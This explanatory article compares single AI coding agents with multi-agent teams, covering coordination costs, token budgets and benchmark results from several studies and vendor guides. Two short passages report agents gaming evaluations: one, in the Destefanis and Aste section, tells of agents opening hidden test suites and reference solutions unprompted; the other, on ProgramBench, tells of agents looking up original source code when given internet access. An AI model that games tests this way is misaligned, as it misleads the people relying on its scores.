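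The guide therefore recommends moving in small steps. A company should first collect about ten sample tasks with known good answers. It should then merge subagents one at a time, starting with those that wait for each other's results or work on the same data, and check which individual tasks got worse. It should run every task more than once, because in one of the guide's examples a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

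Anthropic would still keep subagents in some cases:

- One agent gets measurably worse because its context is too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- One agent keeps choosing the wrong tools, or its instructions contradict each other.

Cornelißen also reports the guide's advice to divide work by the information each part needs, not by subject. Good candidates for separate agents are independent lines of research, components with clean interfaces, and a check by an agent deliberately given no prior knowledge. Under this advice, one agent should change both the hotel's billing code and its refund code, because they share a rule for counting nights.

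### Where the two companies now agree

Both companies changed their advice less than the headlines suggest. Cognition used to tell developers not to build multi-agent systems and now recommends some, but in two of its three recommended arrangements the extra agent doesn't write code. Anthropic said in 2025 that most coding offered little parallel work, and its 2026 guide still cites its research system as a good use of subagents. Both now favour one agent that holds the whole task and makes the decisions, with helpers that read, search or check. They also accept parallel writing when the parts are separate enough. Cognition has a manager agent that directs several Devins, and Anthropic had a group of agents write a C compiler.

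The two companies still differ in why they use a second agent. Anthropic's advice on coding treats subagents mainly as a way to keep the lead agent's context short, so the need for them shrinks as models handle long contexts better. Cognition uses other agents to add judgement, either from a stronger model or from an agent that hasn't seen the writer's reasoning. Better models could reduce the need for that too, but an agent that reviews its own work will still have seen the reasoning behind it.

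Most of this evidence comes from companies describing products they sell. Devin Review's bug count advertises that product, and the October guide promotes Anthropic's migration kit. The guide's main advice is somewhat more credible because Anthropic charges by the token, and fewer subagents usually use fewer tokens. Controls are mostly missing. The research system was compared with a single agent, but that agent probably used about a quarter as many tokens. Cognition's review figure has no baseline, and the customer comparisons have no published scores. Cornelißen also mentions an outside test by Vals AI, which found in October 2026 that agent teams did hardly better at much higher cost.

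None of these reports includes a count of stuck runs, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that a single agent is inherently vulnerable. Cognition's experience does support the weaker claim that an agent working alone leaves errors another agent can find. But a reviewer that waits for a finished change can't help an agent that gets stuck before finishing one, and a stronger model on call helps only if the agent asks.

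## What coordination costs when agents share a task

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s. The book introduced Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, some work can't be divided, and people who share a job have to keep each other informed. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair has to talk, the amount of communication grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

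*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) applies the formula to coding agents. It compares a team in which any agent may talk to any other with one whose members talk mainly to a lead agent. If all communication goes through the lead, *n* agents need only *n* − 1 channels.

| Agents | Pairs that might talk | Channels through a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
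| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |

Fewer channels don't always mean fewer messages. Suppose a lead has 15 subagents, each working on one part of the hotel program. If the parts share only the rule for counting nights, the lead can state the rule in every opening message, and the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of subagents. But if every part depends on every other, the subagents have to make 105 pairwise agreements. Each agreement takes at least two messages, one from a subagent to the lead and one from the lead to another subagent, so at least 210 messages end up in the lead's context. A lead therefore avoids this quadratic growth only when the parts depend on a few shared decisions, preferably ones it can make in advance.

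### One agent and several on a matched budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- **One agent** works alone, for at most ten rounds per task.
- **Independent agents** work separately, three at a time, and the system merges their answers without checking them.
- **A lead agent** directs three subagents for up to five rounds and checks what they return.
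- **Debating agents**, again three, exchange arguments over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **A hybrid team** has a lead agent, but its subagents can also message each other.

Every design got the same tools, task prompts and budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Three agents sharing that budget have about 1,600 tokens each.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, used four sets of tasks, none of them coding. Finance Agent consists of questions that an entry-level analyst might have to answer. BrowseComp-Plus involves research across many web pages, WorkBench involves office jobs such as managing email and calendars, and PlanCraft involves crafting objects in the game Minecraft. The table shows how many tasks one agent solved and how much better or worse three of the team designs did relative to that score.

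| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Lead agent | Debating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

A financial question is easy to split, because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. But in PlanCraft, every action changes the stock of materials that later actions need, so one agent may plan to turn the last planks into sticks while another plans to use them for a chest. Across all four sets of tasks and all team designs, teams did 3.5% worse on average than a single agent.

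The budgets were probably less equal than the design suggests. The single agent and the lead-agent team solved almost the same share of tasks overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had about three times as much success per 1,000 tokens. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the matched budget left out messages. This makes the result worse for the teams than it looks, because with equal token use the single agent could have done more work.

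Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns a team takes, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, which grows a little more slowly than the square of the team's size. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent took 7.2 on average. They tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents under a lead agent.

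### The 17.2-fold error figure

People often cite this study for the claim that independent agents multiply errors 17.2 times and that a lead agent limits this to 4.4 times. The December version defines this "error amplification" as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. That definition can't be right, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and 17.2 times that would be 918%.

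The last column below divides each design's actual failure rate by the single agent's.

| Design | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Quoted error figure | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Lead agent | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Debating agents | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

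In a later version, Kim and colleagues call the quoted figures trace-level measurements, meaning that they measure extra work in the records of the runs. The ratio of errors on whole tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3, so independent agents failed more often than one agent, but far less than 17 times as often.

Teams whose members communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The lead agent was especially good at catching omissions, where an agent forgets something established earlier. Omissions occurred in 8.3% of its team's work, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% of single agents' work. But communication produced errors that a single agent can't make, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8% with a lead agent, 3.2% in debates and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated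 rules for who talks to whom.

This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' idea that a second agent can correct the first. But the corrections didn't raise the overall score, because the teams lost about as much elsewhere as they gained.

### The later coding tests

The later version adds 20 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. Each figure below is an average over nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

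| Design | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Independent agents | 44.4% | 35.0% |
| Lead agent | 50.6% | 27.8% |
| Debating agents | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Hybrid team | 51.1% | 29.4% |

With so few problems, differences of a few points could be luck. The averages also don't show that weak and strong models fared differently. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the problems alone and between 25% and 35% in teams, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved in every team design. For the six models that solved at least half the problems alone, teams beat the single agent in one of 24 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in 22.

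Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and coding benchmark, but part of that success may be due to luck. With 20 problems, a model's score can easily be 10 points too high or too low by chance, and a single agent that got lucky will look hard to beat when a team tries the same problems. Luck could explain many of the small losses, though not a rise from 5% to 35%.

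The rule also has exceptions. On SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE-agent solved 59.1% of the problems with GPT-5.4, well above the threshold, and the icat-agent team solved 67.4%. That team had better tools and a tester that kept its tests secret. Kim and colleagues tested general arrangements and gave single agents and teams the same tools. The published version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

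### Messages and files in coding teams

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and nearly every use of a file in 1,902 runs of coding teams. Each agent was a separate Claude Code process on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them shared a workspace, and any agent could message any other. The teams worked on two kinds of small Python task:

- In the *distributed* task, the researchers cut the specification of one function into four parts, such as the validation rules and the discount calculation, and dealt them out. Nobody knew who held what.
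- In the *chained* task, the program was a series of steps, and each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps. The agents had to agree on what each step would pass to the next.

On the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. All 30 runs succeeded, so the extra messages did not raise the success rate. In the teams of eight, four agents had no part of the specification, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

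On the chained task, too, the number of messages grew almost quadratically with the number of agents, as expected from Brooks's formula, but most of the growth came from agents introducing themselves to each other early in the run. After that, each agent kept in regular touch with only some of the others. On a longer chain of 16 steps, the number of messages stopped growing, at 47.0 per run for eight agents and 46.8 for sixteen.

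Destefanis and Aste explain this plateau by a switch to broadcasts, which are single messages to the whole team. Eight agents sent 12.3 broadcasts and 34.6 personal messages per run, while sixteen sent 34.0 and 12.2. If agents read every message they receive, the number of messages read rose from about 121 per run with eight agents to about 522 with sixteen, even though the number sent stayed about the same.

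Shared files also let an agent tell many others something by writing it once. When the researchers required teams to coordinate through files on the distributed task, output tokens fell by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight. At list prices, this cut the output cost of an eight-agent run from roughly $4.30 to $2.50. The agents, which reread their context on every turn, also reread less in total, about 6.6 million tokens per run instead of 10.5 million.

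On the chained task, the same rule raised output tokens by 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. Files save money when agents would otherwise repeat themselves in messages, but these agents already passed their work along in files, since each step reads what the previous one wrote, so the rule only made them write more. With sixteen agents, it raised tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without the rule.

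On an eight-step chain that calculates invoices, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, and teams of eight failed all ten. In the eight-agent teams, the agent writing the tax step was told to pass on unrounded figures, and the agent writing the formatting step was told to round once at the end, so each had only half of the rounding convention. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and had both instructions. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in all ten runs but never settled it.

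More communication probably would not have helped, since the agents had already discussed the right subject. Yan's Flappy Bird example concerned decisions that agents make without noticing. Here the agents noticed the problem and still failed, because neither was responsible for the decision.

Telling one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator didn't concentrate messages on that agent or reliably improve success rates. A lead agent reduces the number of communication channels only if the software makes the other agents go through it.

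Some of the success rates in the main runs are suspect, because agents opened the hidden test suite in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77 without being told to. Destefanis and Aste therefore ran another 244 eight-agent runs with decoys in place of the real files. Agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of these runs. The coordinator still made no difference, and compulsory files still replaced most of the messages.

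The number of messages agents exchange also varies widely between repeated experiments. When the researchers collected two sets of runs of the same distributed configuration, with identical prompts and the same model, teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other. One or two runs of such a task are therefore a poor guide to how many messages the next will take.

### Web applications and the choice of measure

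Wu and colleagues tested a much wider range of team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents. They had the teams build eight small web applications, such as a library system and a ticket-booking site, using the model Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call eight the empirical optimum.

That optimum doesn't minimize the bill, because total tokens kept rising as the team grew. If one agent builds an application with 10,000 tokens and eight agents build it with 40,000, tokens per agent fall by half, to 5,000, but the application costs four times as much. The scaling experiment also didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications, so it can't show that the extra tokens were worth spending.

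Wu and colleagues based their design on another of Brooks's ideas, the surgical team. One surgeon operates while specialists assist, so only a few people have to agree on what the operation is. In Wu and colleagues' design, a coordinator divides the work, passes results between specialists and assembles the program. Specialists contact each other directly only when their parts depend on each other.

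They compared this team with Claude Code and with MetaGPT, a framework whose agents play the roles of a software company, on five web applications:

| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 s |
| Surgical team, same tasks | 84% | 7,637 | 136 s |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 s |
| Surgical team, same tasks | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 s |

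The surgical team easily beat MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens, so its advantage could have come from better organisation or from more work. Against Claude Code, it scored 3.7 percentage points higher and took a third longer. Nearly all of that gain came from two of the five applications, the birthday reminder and the equipment-lending system. On the other three, the two systems scored almost the same.

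The token counts also warrant caution. For one application, Claude Code supposedly wrote 1,070 useful lines of code with 1,174 tokens, barely over one token per line. The applications were also tiny by the standards of current agents, and a coordinator has little to do when the whole job takes seven or eight model calls. The study describes a structure that keeps the number of channels low, but provides no good evidence yet that the structure beats a single agent.

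### The collaboration tax

Most of these comparisons mix two effects, because a team may fail at a task that is hard for anyone or at one that is easy until several agents have to share it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, isolate the second effect with tasks that a single agent can normally solve. They split the information for each task into two halves, neither of which is enough to find the answer, and define the tax for a model *M* on a task *T* as

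tax(*M*, *T*) = score of one copy with all the information − score of two copies with half each.

Suppose one copy of a model has a list of how many nights each of ten hotel guests stayed, and another copy has a list of their nightly rates. They must work out together which guest owes the most. If one copy with both lists scores 95 out of 100 on average and the pair scores 60, the coordination tax is 35 points, or 37% of the single copy's score. The model and the facts are the same in both cases, so the loss comes from having to share the facts.

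Sun and colleagues measured how much coordination lowers scores by comparing two copies of a model with one. They used 32 tasks and 11 models and ran each combination 50 times. The pairs could exchange up to 50 messages, which gave them a chance to reconsider, so the single copy could also criticise and revise its answer. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when paired. More capable models lost less, but even the strongest lost some. Every model lost most on tasks that involve routes through a space, less on questions about relations and least on puzzles with constraints.

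Failed conversations usually went wrong in one or more of four ways, which would look like this in the hotel example:

1. An agent uses a rate that appears in neither list.
2. It doesn't ask its partner for a number that it lacks.
3. It names a guest before anyone has put the two lists together.
4. Its partner accepts the answer without recalculating it.

None of these failures is an arithmetic error, and Sun and colleagues recovered a substantial part of the loss by adding an instruction to the prompt against each one. The eight-agent invoice teams seem to have failed in the third way, since they talked about rounding but never combined what the two agents knew.

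The tasks force the agents to divide information that would fit easily into one context. Coding teams can often avoid this, because a lead agent can read the code itself or show a subagent the whole specification. They lose performance only on what they fail to share, so the measured loss is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The solo score also depends on one agent being able to handle all the information at once. On a project too large for one context, that score would fall, and the loss from coordination could shrink or even become a gain.

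*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that two models working together on coding also did worse than one alone.

### When splitting the work saves tokens

Splitting the work can also lower token use, because several short conversations take fewer tokens to resend than one long one. In the earlier example, the single agent sent 2.36 million tokens over 40 calls, while four agents with 10 calls each sent 1.16 million. If coordination raises their work to 16 calls each, or 64 in total, they send 2.24 million, still less than the single agent, but at 17 calls each they send more.

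With caching, however, the four agents with 10 calls each cost as much as the single agent, although they sent half as many tokens. A team that uses fewer tokens therefore doesn't necessarily cost less.

### Who checks the work

The case for a supervisor depends on the other agents checking their own work as carefully as before. People often check less carefully in a group, where each person may leave a problem to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and AI agents might do it too. In the pairs that failed in Sun and colleagues' study, one agent often accepted the other's answer without recalculating it, although the study doesn't show whether the same model checks more carefully when it works alone.

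If agents check their own work less when they have a reviewer, the reviewer may only replace the checks they stopped making. For example, an agent working alone might catch 70% of its own mistakes, leaving 30%. If it relies on a reviewer and catches only 50%, and the reviewer finds 40% of the rest, 30% of the mistakes still remain, and the user has paid for two agents. Liu and colleagues' test of their supervisor could hardly have revealed this effect, because it covered only problems that the single agent had already failed.

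Giving one agent a specific question to answer might work better than giving it a general duty to check. Destefanis and Aste found no benefit from naming a coordinator, but the title didn't make that agent responsible for anything specific. In the eight-agent invoice teams, no agent was responsible for deciding where to round.

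## Building web applications with one agent or a team

A web application seems well suited to a team because different agents can write its parts: a database, a server program, the pages users see, and the files that install and start everything. But the parts also have to fit together. If the hotel's booking page sends an arrival as `10/03/2026 15:00` and the server expects `2026-03-10`, every booking fails, even though each part works when its author tests it.

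In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks and writes as it works. At each level, it built every application once as a single agent and once as a lead with subagents, for a total of eight setups.

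A lead could run up to five subagents at once, and the subagents couldn't start helpers of their own. Both leads got the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each part, then combine and verify the results. Otherwise, the single agents and the teams had the same task prompt, working environment and grader.

### How browser agents grade an application

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that Vals AI used. Its 100 specifications, half of them held back as a test set, are written from the viewpoint of a customer without technical knowledge. One is for Zeeter, a site where people post short messages, follow each other, and like or comment on posts. Some applications also need to send emails or take payments.

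Each specification comes with between 6 and 23 workflows, which are things a user should be able to do. The grading goes like this:

1. The grading software starts the application. If it doesn't start, every workflow fails.
2. For each workflow, a browser agent opens a new browser session. This is a language model that looks at the screen, clicks and types as a person would.
3. The browser agent carries out the workflow's substeps, such as creating an account, posting a message and commenting on it, and judges whether each one worked.
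4. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

In Vals AI's run of the experiment, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps worked. Grading does not cover the code, so agents can build the application however they like, and badly organised or insecure code does not lower their scores as long as the pages work.

Tran and colleagues checked the grader by having people carry out 1,401 of the substeps by hand. The browser agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the human testers on 86.4% of them, nearly as often as the testers agreed with each other (89% to 94%). Agreement depends heavily on the model, and a browser agent running on GPT-5.2 agreed with the testers only 36% of the time.

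### What the teams gained and what they cost

| Model and effort | Design | Score | Mean cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol, medium** | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| **GPT-6 Sol, maximum** | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, medium** | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
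| | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, maximum** | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Vals AI compared each team with the single agent on the same model and effort, one application at a time, to see whether the teams also did better. The 95% intervals below show the range of true gains that fit the data.

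| Team compared with one agent | Gain in points | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | +7.3 | +2.3 to +12.4 | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | +1.4 | −1.7 to +4.5 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | −0.3 | −3.2 to +2.5 | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | +3.4 | −1.4 to +8.3 | 5.1 times |

Only Sol's gain at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005). If the team made no real difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in 200 experiments. Vals AI made four comparisons, but the chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck is still only about 2%. The other three gains could be zero, or real but too small to detect with 50 applications. For Opus at maximum effort, a gain of eight points is still possible.

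The significant gain came from the setup with the lowest single-agent score. Kim and colleagues also found that teams mainly help weak single agents, but Sol alone scored far above their threshold of about 45%. The two figures measure different things, though, because applications here can receive partial credit, which was mostly not possible for tasks in the earlier study.

Sol's subagents wrote code in parallel, which Yan advised against in a 2025 post. Mismatches between the parts would have lowered the score, but the teams still scored at least as high as the single agent. Either the subagents rarely made conflicting decisions on these applications, or the lead found and fixed the conflicts when it tested the result.

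### Reasoning effort as another way to spend the money

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and the provider charges for this text as output. The effort setting controls how much of it they write. Anthropic says that effort affects every token Claude produces, including tool calls and replies, so it can also change how much an agent reads and tests. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude thinks moderately at medium effort and may skip thinking on very simple requests, while at maximum effort it always thinks, with no limit on depth.

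OpenAI's models have a similar setting. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, says that on the earlier GPT-5.5 it improves the output but costs more and takes longer. A user can therefore spend more on the same agent instead of adding another, and the extra work needs no handovers because it happens in one conversation.

For Sol, raising the single agent's effort from medium to maximum added 11.4 points, while adding subagents at medium effort added 7.3. But the higher effort cost $4.82 per application, against $3.07 for the medium-effort team, and took three times as long. The team was also slightly cheaper per extra point, at about $0.25 compared with about $0.32 for the higher effort.

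An equal-cost comparison would need a single Sol agent that spends $3.07, but Vals AI tested no effort level between medium and maximum. Linear interpolation between the two single-agent results gives 83.5% at that price, close to the team's 84.9%. If most of the gain from extra effort comes early, as it often does with extra spending, the real figure would be higher and the single agent might match or beat the team. The same money would also have paid for two and a half separate attempts at medium effort, with a selector to choose the best.

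The choice of model mattered more than either. One Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, beating one Sol agent at maximum effort on score, price and time, although Vals AI didn't test whether the difference in score was significant. Sol's medium-effort team was the fastest of the eight setups and is still the best option in the table under $4 per application.

Higher effort didn't help Opus, whose single agent scored 1.7 points lower at maximum than at medium. Tran and colleagues had seen something similar with older models on 20 applications, where OpenAI's model and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with more effort but Opus 4.6 did not. They attributed this to Opus treating the setting as a suggestion and deciding for itself how much to think. That can't be the reason here, because the Opus 5.5 agent did respond to the setting, costing almost six times as much and running nearly four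 times as long. Anthropic gives a more likely explanation in its advice on the related model Opus 5, which warns that maximum effort may bring diminishing returns and can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks.

These results bear on Liu and colleagues' claim that an agent working alone can't correct itself. The weakest single agent, Sol at medium effort, improved with helpers but improved more when it worked longer alone. Evidently it could correct much of what it got wrong without a second agent.

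Testing may explain much of the gain in both cases. Tran and colleagues found that, among 16 older models, those that used the browser more while building, mostly to test their own application, scored higher (a correlation of 0.72). GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. Sol's lead also tested the finished application itself and was instructed to verify the result. Giving a single agent the same instruction would have shown how much of the 7.3 points came from the instruction alone. That share may be small, since the benchmark's published prompt already includes an instruction, in capital letters, to test before submitting.

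Vals AI doesn't report how many of the October runs got stuck. When it inspected earlier runs in *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), it found that weaker models often spent many turns on the settings that connect an application's pages to its database, and some never solved the problem. Others submitted unfinished work with plenty of turns left. The best models kept going until they had tested a working application.

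### Why Opus's team cost $122 per application

At maximum effort, the Opus team cost $98 more per application than the single agent, or about $29 for each of its 3.4 extra points, and those points may be luck. Vals AI attributes most of the teams' extra spending to cached input, because every subagent rereads its own conversation, including the specification, with every model call. The median amount of cached text that the agents reread per application was:

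| Agent | Cached tokens reread |
|---|---|
| Opus, working alone | 55 million |
| Opus team, lead | 17 million |
| Opus team, subagents together | 224 million |

If the subagents' conversations averaged 150,000 tokens, 224 million tokens would mean about 1,500 model calls for one application. Dividing the work perfectly would have reduced the amount of reread text, but it rose more than fourfold, so the team must have done far more work in total than the single agent.

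However, rereading costs little per token. At the $0.20 per million tokens listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the team's 241 million tokens cost about $48 and the single agent's 55 million cost $11, which leaves about $61 of the $98 difference unexplained. Part of the rest must come from storing new text and from the agents' output, which both cost far more per token. If Vals AI counts storing text as cached input, its explanation could still hold. A few very expensive runs may also have raised the average cost, which is a mean, while the token counts are medians. One team ran out of time while still checking its work, and Vals AI estimates that this run cost about $189.

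### Two ways to lead a team

The two lead agents had the same instructions but organised the work differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a contract, a document describing how the parts of the application would fit together. It then sent out subagents in waves, first builders, then testers.

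The contract addresses the problem in Yan's Flappy Bird example. If it states that every arrival is a calendar date in one format, the agent that writes the booking page and the agent that writes the server don't have to guess. But the builders can't start until the contract is written, and if they work in waves, each group has to wait for the slowest member of the group before it.

Suppose one agent needs 60 minutes to build an application, and four subagents can each build a quarter of it in 15. If a lead agent takes 5 minutes to divide the work and 10 to test the result, the team finishes in 30 minutes. If the lead instead spends 10 minutes writing a contract, runs three 15-minute waves of subagents in turn to build, test and repair the application, and spends 10 minutes on a final check, the team takes 65 minutes. That is longer than the single agent takes, even though four agents worked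 in parallel for most of the time.

At maximum effort, Sol's team finished in 28 minutes, compared with 38 for a single agent, while Opus's team took 174 minutes, compared with 75. At medium effort, Sol's team was only half a minute faster, so dividing the work and combining the results used up almost all the time the subagents saved.

The experiment can't show whether the contract and the waves caused the delay or made the applications better, because the two leads ran on different models and, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Teams* (2026), in different harnesses. To separate these effects, Vals AI would have to test each model leading a team in both ways. The comparisons between a team and a single agent on the same model don't have this problem.

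### Scores near the ceiling

Each setup built each application only once, and the same model can produce very different applications from the same specification. In a test by Tran and colleagues, one set of six applications by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 37.6% over repeated gradings, while five new sets built from the same specifications averaged 19.4%. Much of this variation averages out over 50 applications, and the intervals above account for it. They still don't rule out gains of several points, which a larger experiment might detect.

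A team also had little room to improve on Opus's single agent, which scored 91.5% on this benchmark at medium effort. A perfect team could have gained only 8.5 points, and perhaps fewer, because the browser agent sometimes marks a working feature as broken.

Vals AI has since changed the grading. From November 23, 2026, a workflow passes only if every substep works, and a second model checks each failure against screenshots and other records before the failure counts. Vals AI regraded the existing applications behind its public ranking under the new rules, and all the scores fell. On December 3, the highest was 83.5%, for Claude Fable 5.2, followed by Opus 5.5 at 78.5% and GPT-6 Sol at 71.6%. Those runs all used OpenHands, so their scores aren't comparable with the October table.

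Under the stricter rules, a single broken substep now fails a workflow, which leaves more room for a team to show an advantage, particularly one with its own testers. Vals AI could also apply these rules to the October applications, which would only require grading them again.

Every application in the benchmark also uses the same few web technologies, and the specifications are short. A single agent can build one in minutes, and the whole job may fit in one context. The experiment therefore gives subagents little chance to help by keeping the lead agent's conversation short, which is the benefit Anthropic emphasises in its coding advice.

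## Rebuilding whole programs with and without subagents

The web applications in Vals AI's experiment were small enough for one agent to build in minutes. Lyu and colleagues gave agents larger jobs, rebuilding entire programs and libraries, and tested whether a single agent could get the benefit of subagents more cheaply.

### The two benchmarks

NL2Repo gives the agent only an empty folder and a written specification (*NL2Repo-Bench*, 2025), so the agent can't compare its library with a working original. Hidden tests import the library and call its functions. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists scores of 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.3% for Claude Opus 5, which leaves room for a team of agents to score higher.

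*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working original program to run. To make the hidden tests, an agent tried many inputs on the original and recorded what the program did. A rebuilt program passes a test if it behaves the same way. The median task has 770 tests, and the originals range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code.

Yang and colleagues cut off internet access because agents cheated when they had it. When they tested four models with access, a panel of models flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by three of them, mostly for looking up the original source code. When the benchmark was released in May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per task, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 260.

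If the hotel's booking program were a ProgramBench task, the agent could enter the January guest's dates into the original program and see that it bills three nights. A hidden test might use the March guest's dates, so the agent would have to think of trying a stay like that.

### Thirty random tasks from each benchmark

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ten at each level of difficulty. In the solo setup, one agent worked alone in Codex. In the team setup, an added sentence gave a lead agent permission to start subagents, which Codex otherwise forbids. The lead agent could run up to 20 subagents at once and decided how many to use and for what. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours.

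The lead agent used subagents in every GPT-5.6 Sol run, typically seven to ten. In one version of the team, the subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model.

| Benchmark and model | Design | Score | Mean cost | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol** | One agent | 67.7% | $3.02 | 27 min |
| | Team, Luna subagents | 65.3% | $5.12 | 34 min |
| | Team, Sol subagents | 70.6% | $11.56 | 19 min |
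| **ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol** | One agent | 76.2% | $5.69 | 39 min |
| | Team, Luna subagents | 74.0% | $6.08 | 28 min |
| | Team, Sol subagents | 77.4% | $18.32 | 40 min |
| **ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol** | One agent | 69.5% | $1.77 | 18 min |
| | Team | 71.0% | $5.52 | 24 min |
| **ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol** | One agent | 79.5% | $5.50 | 61 min |
| | Team | 84.2% | $14.30 | 52 min |

Lyu and colleagues priced the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol runs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so differences in those costs reflect the tokens each model used.

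With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added 1.2 points on ProgramBench at 3.2 times the cost, and 2.9 points on NL2Repo at 3.8 times the cost. The largest gain, 4.7 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, came mostly from one task, hush, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. The median gain per task was only 1.5 points.

On NL2Repo, the team was ahead early, with 47.2% after five minutes against 16.9% for one agent. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules written in parallel start passing right away. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, and none can pass until an agent writes the file that joins the parts. The team's lead agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, and the single agent after 9.0.

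On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent scored higher than the team at equal cost until the team had spent about $23 per task. After $3, the single agent averaged 67.6%, while the team had no working program yet. For the price of an average team run, a user could also have run a single agent three times and kept the program that best matched the original, but Lyu and colleagues did not try this.

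### How much two runs of the same system differ

Two runs of the same single agent on the same ProgramBench task differed by 7.1 points on average, and two runs of the same team by 6.5. The median difference for the single agent was 2.6 points, so most tasks gave similar results both times and a few varied widely. On quinn, a networking library, the team scored 1.0 point higher than the single agent in the first round of runs and 28.4 higher in the second. On ripsecrets, the team scored 2.6 points higher in the first round and 15.7 lower in the second. The difference between the team and the single agent changed sign between rounds on 10 of the 30 tasks.

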